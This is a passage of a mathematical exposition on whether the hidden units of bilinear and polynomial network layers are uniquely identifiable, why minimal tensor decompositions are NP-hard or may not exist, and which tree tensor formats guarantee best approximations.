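The generic conditions in Domanov and De Lathauwer's table still don't cover the layer with 2,048 hidden units and only 512 outputs, because each requires either as many outputs as hidden units or about twice as many inputs. Uniqueness is plausible because the layer's units have about 3.1 million free parameters while its outputs have 67 million coefficients, but this count doesn't prove it. *Bronowski's conjecture and the identifiability of projective varieties* (2022) may help prove it, because it reduces many uniqueness questions to calculating a dimension.

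Block terms have a practical advantage over eigenvectors in a stack because they don't depend on the basis at a bond. In the earlier example, doubling the hidden feature x1² and halving the next layer's product changed the eigenfeatures for x1²x2², but the hidden unit that multiplies the two features stays the same up to scale.

### Uniqueness in deep networks

Most theorems about deep networks concern a simpler layer, which raises each hidden unit to a fixed power. Usevich and colleagues derive their earlier result, for layers that never get wider, from their localisation theorem. The theorem treats each pair of neighbouring weight matrices as a small network, with its input width reduced to that of the narrowest layer so far. If, for almost all weights, each small network has only finitely many representations (not counting reordering and rescaling), then so does the deep network.

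This also gives conditions for networks that widen. With squaring layers, a hidden layer of width n can feed a layer of at most n(n + 1)/2 units, because n numbers have only that many distinct pairwise products and any further squares would be redundant. Usevich and colleagues show that layers after a bottleneck of width b can safely widen to b(b − 1)/2 units. For a bottleneck of 256, the safe width is 32,640 and the absolute limit is 32,896.

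A network with finitely many representations can still have more than one, but Usevich and colleagues conjecture that, under the same conditions, almost all networks have exactly one, with exceptions such as their two-output example above. They also prove that adding one unnecessary unit to any hidden layer creates infinitely many representations. Redundant units in a trained network must therefore be removed before its parts can be unique.

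Skip connections make features easier to identify. In *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable*, Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn (2026) study networks whose layers compute x + (Wx)², where the square is applied to each entry. For almost all weights, at any depth and width, the network's function determines every W up to the signs of its rows. The units can't be reordered or rescaled, because each one adds its square to its own coordinate of x. The proof recovers the last layer by comparing polynomial degrees, removes it, and repeats.

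For ordinary power networks without skip connections, the known proofs that weights are unique up to reordering and rescaling require very high powers. One bound that Dahlgren and colleagues cite would require a power of more than 1.5 million at width 256. For networks that apply a general polynomial to each hidden unit, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* that weights are unique up to reordering in two cases: networks with one hidden layer of sufficiently high degree, and deep networks whose degrees grow from layer to layer. *The Geometry of Polynomial Group Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) proves uniqueness at every depth, even with squared activations, when a symmetry group determines which weights are shared.

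None of these theorems directly covers stacked bilinear layers. Rewriting a bilinear unit as two squares gives the pair opposite output weights, which random weights would almost never have, and it brings back the cosh and sinh ambiguity. The result for skip connections doesn't transfer either. A skip connection fixes the basis of a bilinear layer's inputs and outputs, but the extra matrix D still allows the hidden units between them to be reordered and rescaled. How close to unique a typical bilinear stack is remains an open question. The three networks P, Q and R for the running example show that ambiguity can survive small changes to the weights.

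### Canonical forms and repeated training

Canonical forms are unique under far weaker conditions. The singular vectors of a matrix are unique up to sign if its singular values are distinct and nonzero, and the same holds for ODT's directions at a bond. But this uniqueness comes from requiring the directions to be perpendicular, and without that requirement the matrix has many other factorisations.

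To see the difference, let p = x1 and q = (x1 + x2)/√2, which are patterns 45 degrees apart, and let the outputs be

y1 = p² + q² and y2 = p² + 2q².

By Kruskal's theorem, p² and q² are the only two squares that can be combined to give both outputs. The leading eigenvectors of y1 and y2 are each unique up to sign, but neither is one of the patterns. The eigenvector of y1 is at 22.5 degrees, halfway between the two patterns, and that of y2 is at about 32 degrees.

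Nearly equal eigenvalues also make the directions unstable. The matrices diag(1.01, 1) and [[1, 0.01], [0.01, 1]] differ by at most 0.01 in each entry, but the eigenvectors of the first are the coordinate axes and those of the second are tilted by 45 degrees. In a deep network, the canonical form is unique for the layerwise tensor but not for the function the network computes, so the two earlier networks have different directions between their layers even though both compute x1²x2².

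One can also test whether separate training runs lead to the same directions. Pearce and colleagues compared single-layer MNIST models over five runs. The leading eigenvectors for the same digit had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, averaged over the digits. The similarity was generally higher for larger models, and keeping only a few eigenvectors reduced accuracy in much the same way across model sizes.

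A similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 to 37 degrees. Two random directions in the 784-dimensional pixel space would typically have a similarity of about 0.03, so the agreement is well above chance, but it mainly shows that the runs learned similar functions. Any fixed method applied to similar interaction matrices tends to give similar answers, provided the leading eigenvalue is well separated from the rest. The average image of a "3" would also be highly consistent across training sets, even though it is not a mechanism. Comparing the units' products p and q across runs would test the hidden units more directly. The result is also limited to one layer and an easy dataset, where the ten digits supply the same output directions in every run.

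### From unique parts to features

Usevich and colleagues call identifiability a key property for ensuring interpretability. The argument is that if a function has only one decomposition of a given kind, its parts don't depend on the random seed or the analyst's choice of basis, so they could reasonably be called the network's own. Without uniqueness, different sets of parts can explain the same function equally exactly.

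This is a good reason to prefer unique decompositions, but it doesn't show that the parts mean anything. Under the conditions above, a layer with random, untrained weights almost certainly has a unique decomposition too, even though its hidden units represent nothing.

The argument works better in chemistry, where researchers use tensor decompositions to separate the fluorescence of the substances in a mixture. As Chiantini and colleagues describe, a unique decomposition recovers the spectrum of each substance. Physical theory gives a reason to expect one term per substance, but no comparable theory implies that a trained network has one concept per hidden unit. A concept might be spread over several units, or a unit might represent more than one concept.

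Uniqueness also depends on which kinds of parts we allow. The same quadratic function may have one decomposition into products of linear functions, another into squares of perpendicular linear functions, and a third into a longer list of squares, with each output using only a few. Each decomposition could be unique under its own rules, so we can't use uniqueness to decide which rules match how the network works.

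Finally, a uniquely identified unit may play no role on real inputs. A unit that multiplies two pixels that are never bright together is as identifiable as any other, because the theorems apply to networks that agree on every possible input. If the networks only have to agree on real inputs, much of the uniqueness disappears. Testing whether a unit matters requires removing or changing it and measuring the effect on the network's outputs.

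## Why is the smallest decomposition hard to find, or missing altogether?

The weights of a trained bilinear layer already give one decomposition of its tensor, with one term for each hidden unit. A decomposition with fewer terms would be easier to interpret, so the aim is to find the smallest one. For a matrix, the SVD does this. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank, and keeping the r largest gives the best approximation of rank r. But for tensors of order 3, computing the rank is NP-hard, and many of these tensors have no best approximation with a given number of terms.

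### What the hardness theorems cover

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

Håstad, in *Tensor Rank is NP-complete* (1990), proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a tensor with rational entries has rank at most r. The proof encodes a logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables and m clauses. Each clause lists three variables or their negations, at least one of which must be true. The tensor has size (n + 2m + 2) × 3n × (3n + m). Its rank is 4n + 2m if some assignment satisfies all the clauses, and larger if none does. Each variable contributes a 2-by-2 identity matrix, and the encoding leaves two efficient ways to split it into rank-1 matrices:

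[[1, 0], [0, 1]] = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [0, 1]] = [[1, 1], [0, 0]] + [[0, −1], [0, 1]].

One split stands for "true" and the other for "false". A clause needs only two more terms if one of its variables has the right split. A formula with three variables and two clauses gives a 9 × 9 × 11 tensor, and the question is whether its rank is 16.

The rank of a tensor can depend on which numbers the terms may contain. *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard* (Hillar and Lim, 2009) constructs a tensor with rational entries that has rank 2 over the real numbers but a higher rank over the rationals. Håstad's theorem therefore doesn't automatically apply to real numbers, but the paper shows that Håstad's proof still works for real and complex numbers. It also proves that finding the best rank-1 approximation is NP-hard, even for symmetric tensors, and conjectures that computing the symmetric rank is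 NP-hard too. *How Hard Is the Tensor Rank?* (Shitov, 2016) proves that conjecture.

Shitov also showed that deciding whether the rank is at most r is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution. *The Complexity of Tensor Rank*, by Schaefer and Štefankovič, gives an equivalent result for fields such as the real numbers. If the terms may contain only integers, no algorithm can decide the question for every tensor.

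| Question | For a matrix | For a tensor of order 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Is the rank at most r?** | Count the nonzero singular values | NP-hard |
| **Which rank-1 tensor is closest?** | Take the leading singular vectors | NP-hard |
| **Is λ an eigenvalue?** | Check whether det(M − λI) = 0 | NP-hard over the real numbers |
| **Which tensor of rank at most r is closest?** | Keep the r largest singular values | May not exist if r is 2 or more |

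The result on rank-1 approximation applies directly to bilinear layers. For a symmetrised layer, the best rank-1 approximation is a single squared unit. Finding it is equivalent to finding the input of length 1 that produces the longest output vector. If that output has length σ, the squared error is ‖A‖² − σ². With one output, σ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the interaction matrix and is easy to compute. With many outputs, the problem is NP-hard. Hillar and Lim prove this by encoding the size of a graph's largest clique (a set of vertices that are all connected to each other) in such a layer.

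Håstad's theorem on rank applies less directly, because the rank of a symmetrised tensor can exceed the number of hidden units the function needs. As the previous section showed, symmetrising can turn one hidden unit into two terms. In the running example, two hidden units are enough, but the symmetrised tensor has rank 3. The smallest number of hidden units is between half the rank and the rank, so the theorem doesn't by itself prove that finding this number is NP-hard.

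### Colouring a graph with a bilinear layer

The eigenvalue problem is the clearest example of how a bilinear layer can encode a hard problem. An eigenvector of a third-order tensor is a nonzero input x for which the bias-free layer outputs λx. When λ = 0, the problem is to decide whether the layer outputs zero for some nonzero input. Hillar and Lim prove that any method for solving this problem could also be used to decide whether a graph has a valid three-colouring, the NP-complete problem mentioned earlier.

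They represent the colours by the three complex numbers whose cube is 1. The layer's inputs are two numbers, x_i and y_i, for each vertex and one shared number z. Three outputs for each vertex make sure that x_i is a valid colour:

x_i y_i − z², y_i z − x_i² and x_i z − y_i².

Suppose all of these are zero. If z were zero, every x_i and y_i would be zero too, so z is nonzero and we can rescale the input so that z = 1. Then y_i = x_i² and x_i y_i = 1, which gives x_i³ = 1.

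Each edge between vertices i and j adds the output

x_i² + x_i x_j + x_j².

If the two colours match, this is 3x_i², which isn't zero. If they differ, it equals (x_i³ − x_j³)/(x_i − x_j), which is zero because both cubes are 1. The layer therefore outputs zero for some nonzero input exactly when the graph has a valid colouring.

Splitting each complex number into its real and imaginary parts gives a real layer, and adding spare inputs makes the numbers of inputs and outputs equal. For a graph with four vertices and five edges, Hillar and Lim obtain a layer with 35 inputs and 35 outputs. It has six solutions up to scale, one for each colouring. Adding the sixth edge connects every pair of vertices and leaves no solution.

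### A tensor with no best approximation

Even with unlimited computing power, the best approximation may not exist. de Silva and Lim, in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem*, study the tensor

T = x⊗x⊗y + x⊗y⊗x + y⊗x⊗x,

where ⊗ is the outer product. Let x and y be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and write v^⊗3 for v⊗v⊗v. Multiplying out gives

n(x + y/n)^⊗3 − n x^⊗3 = T + (1/n)(x⊗y⊗y + y⊗x⊗y + y⊗y⊗x) + (1/n²) y^⊗3.

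The left side has only two terms, and its distance from T is √(3/n² + 1/n⁴):

| n | Norms of the two terms | Distance from T |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 10.15 and 10 | 0.17 |
| **100** | 100.02 and 100 | 0.017 |
| **1,000** | 1,000.002 and 1,000 | 0.0017 |

T is the derivative of (x + ty)^⊗3 at t = 0, so the product rule gives it three terms. The two-term approximation is the difference quotient with t = 1/n. As n grows, the two terms get larger and almost cancel.

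T is not exactly the sum of any two rank-1 terms. Fixing the first index of T gives two slices, [[0, 1], [1, 0]] and [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. If T had rank 2, both slices would be combinations of the same two rank-1 matrices. Since the slices are linearly independent, those two rank-1 matrices would be linearly independent combinations of the slices. But a times the first slice plus b times the second has determinant −a², so only multiples of the second slice have rank 1. T therefore has rank 3, and every two-term approximation can be improved on by another two-term approximation.

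The border rank of a tensor is the smallest r for which tensors of rank at most r come arbitrarily close to it. T has border rank 2 but rank 3. De Silva and Lim show that the gap between the two can be arbitrarily large by constructing tensors of rank r that converge to one of rank r + s whenever r is at least 2s.

Tensors like T, which two terms approximate arbitrarily well, are rare among 2 × 2 × 2 tensors. A small random change is almost certain to destroy this property. But far more tensors lack a best approximation, because the error can also approach a positive number without reaching it. For a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor with slices T_1 and T_2, the quadratic det(aT_1 + bT_2) distinguishes the cases. Let Δ be its discriminant:

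| Tensor | Determinant | Δ | Rank | Smallest error with two terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Running example, original weights** | 2ab | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **T** | −a² | 0 | 3 | Approaches 0 |
| **Running example, symmetrised** | −a² − b² | −4 | 3 | Approaches 1 |

The symmetrised example has norm 2. Setting its first entry to zero leaves three entries in the same pattern as T, so the error with two terms can get as close to 1 as we like but always stays above 1.

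Every 2 × 2 × 2 tensor with a negative Δ has no best rank-2 approximation, and the set of these tensors has positive volume. De Silva and Lim prove that the set of tensors without a best rank-2 approximation also has positive volume in every larger size. A different norm wouldn't help with tensors like T, because a sequence that converges in one norm converges in all of them.

### Trying to remove hidden units from a trained layer

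A layer usually cannot be reduced exactly to fewer hidden units. If a decomposition is unique, no shorter one exists, because splitting terms of a shorter one would give infinitely many decompositions of the original length. By the generic uniqueness result in the previous section, for almost all weights, the raw tensor of the language-model layer with 2,048 hidden units has no decomposition with fewer than 2,048 terms. In practice, one would therefore look for an approximation with fewer units.

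The lack of a best approximation also affects the function itself, not only its tensor. Consider a layer with the outputs

y1 = x1x2 and y2 = x1x4 + x2x3,

which three hidden units can compute. Two are not enough, because both products would have to be combinations of y1 and y2. Any combination that includes y2 has an interaction matrix of rank 4, whereas a product of two linear functions has one of rank at most 2. But two units can come arbitrarily close, since

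n(x1 + x3/n)(x2 + x4/n) − n x1x2 = x1x4 + x2x3 + x3x4/n.

With n = 100 and all inputs equal to 1, the two units contribute 102.01 and −100 to y2. Their sum, 2.01, is within 0.5% of the correct value of 2, but the separate contributions look like two large opposing mechanisms that the original layer doesn't have. The size of these contributions depends mostly on when the fitting program stopped.

De Silva and Lim prove that when tensors of rank r converge to one of higher rank, at least two terms in their decompositions must grow without limit. If all the terms stayed bounded, some subsequence would converge to an exact decomposition of the limit with r terms, which its higher rank rules out. Researchers in psychology and chemistry had already seen such diverging terms when fitting real data. De Silva and Lim advise against accepting an "approximate solution" in these cases, because there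 is no true solution to approximate. Their advice is too strict if one only wants to compress the layer, but the lack of a true solution is a good reason not to interpret the individual units.

The result can also depend on the starting point. Alternating least squares, a common fitting method, cycles through the sets of vectors, optimizing each while holding the others fixed. Suppose a layer has the outputs 2x1² and x2², and we approximate its tensor with one term. Given the current vectors v and w, the update for the third vector is proportional to (2v1w1, v2w2). If all three vectors start at the same angle from the first axis, and that angle is more than about 63 degrees, the method converges to x2² and leaves a squared error of 4. From a smaller angle, it converges to 2x1² and leaves a squared error of 1. For the matrix diag(2, 1), the update is proportional to (2v1, v2), and the method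 reaches the best answer from every start except the second axis.

Even if the method finds the smallest decomposition, it may be impossible to confirm that it is the smallest. A decomposition into r terms proves that the rank is at most r, but Håstad points out that there is no general, easily checked proof that the rank is at least r unless NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. Matricisation gives a lower bound, but for an n × n × n tensor this bound never exceeds n, while the largest possible rank grows like n². For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, matricisation therefore can't prove that more than 512 terms are necessary. Kruskal's theorem can also prove that a decomposition is the smallest, but at this size it applies only to decompositions with at most 767 terms.

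### When the problem becomes tractable

The hardness theorems concern the worst case, and some structured cases are easy. If L and R each have linearly independent rows and no two columns of D are proportional, simultaneous diagonalisation recovers the hidden units from the tensor. This method applies the eigenvector calculation from the previous section to two different weighted sums, S and S′, of the outputs' coefficient matrices. The rows of L are eigenvectors of SS′⁻¹, with a pseudoinverse in place of the inverse if there are fewer units than inputs.

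For the running example's original weights, adding and subtracting the two coefficient matrices gives

S = [[1, 3], [−1, −1]], S′ = [[1, −1], [−1, −1]] and SS′⁻¹ = [[−1, −2], [0, 1]].

The eigenvectors are (1, −1) and (1, 0), which are the rows of L up to scale. The transposed matrices give R in the same way, and a linear least-squares fit then gives D. De Silva and Lim's proof for 2 × 2 × 2 tensors with positive Δ uses the same idea, finding two weighted sums of rank 1. The method also shows when two terms are not enough. For T, the corresponding matrix has only one eigenvector, and for the symmetrised example its eigenvalues are imaginary, i and −i.

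This method does not cover the layer with 2,048 hidden units and 512 inputs, because 2,048 rows of length 512 cannot be independent. But if most of the layer's units were redundant and its tensor had only 400 independent terms, the method would find those terms, and the rank of S would prove that 400 is the minimum.

When no exact short decomposition exists, penalizing the size of the terms guarantees that a best approximation does, because the terms stay bounded and the sequence of ever-better fits has a limit. However, the answer then depends on the penalty. Suppose we approximate T with the two-term formula above and add μ times the sum of the terms' squared norms to the squared error. The best n is about (1.5/μ)^¼, which is 11 for μ = 10⁻⁴ and 111 for μ = 10⁻⁸. A weaker penalty improves the fit, but the terms grow without bound as μ approaches zero.

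Requiring the terms to be perpendicular also guarantees that a best approximation exists. Their squared norms then add up to the squared norm of the sum, so large terms can't cancel. The SVD has this property, which is why matrices always have a best approximation. But perpendicular terms mix overlapping patterns, as eigenvectors do. A best approximation can also be hard to find even when it exists. A rank-1 approximation of a tensor has only one term, so nothing can cancel and a best one always exists, but finding it is NP-hard.

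Tree tensor networks avoid the problem by limiting the bond dimensions instead of the number of terms. Each bond dimension is the rank of a matricisation, and matrices of rank at most r cannot converge to one of higher rank. *Low-rank approximate inverse for preconditioning tensor-structured linear systems* (2013) uses this to conclude that every tensor has a best hierarchical Tucker approximation with given bond dimensions. The same holds for matrix product states, which *Geometric Structures in Tensor Representations* (2015) describes as a special case. *Tree-based tensor formats* (2018) extends such existence results to general trees in a wider class of tensor spaces.

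*Low rank tensor recovery via iterative hard thresholding* (2016) notes that finding the best tree approximation exactly is NP-hard in general. The problem is hard even when every bond has dimension 1, because the tree then represents a rank-1 tensor, and finding the best rank-1 approximation is NP-hard. But the hierarchical SVD behind ODT quickly finds an approximation whose error is within a known factor of the smallest possible.

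A bilinear stack has repeated cores, but the canonical form shows that best approximations exist here too. After orthogonalisation, every core below the top has a fixed norm, and the top core has the norm of the whole tensor. Therefore, if a sequence of stacks with the same widths converges to a tensor, their cores stay bounded and have a limit, which is also a stack with those widths. This argument requires full cores. If we also limit the number of hidden units in each layer, every core must itself have a short decomposition, and terms can diverge again. The argument also applies only to the layerwise tensor, not to the polynomial. When all the leaves receive the same input, parts of the tensor can cancel, so the polynomials could converge while the tensors grow without limit.
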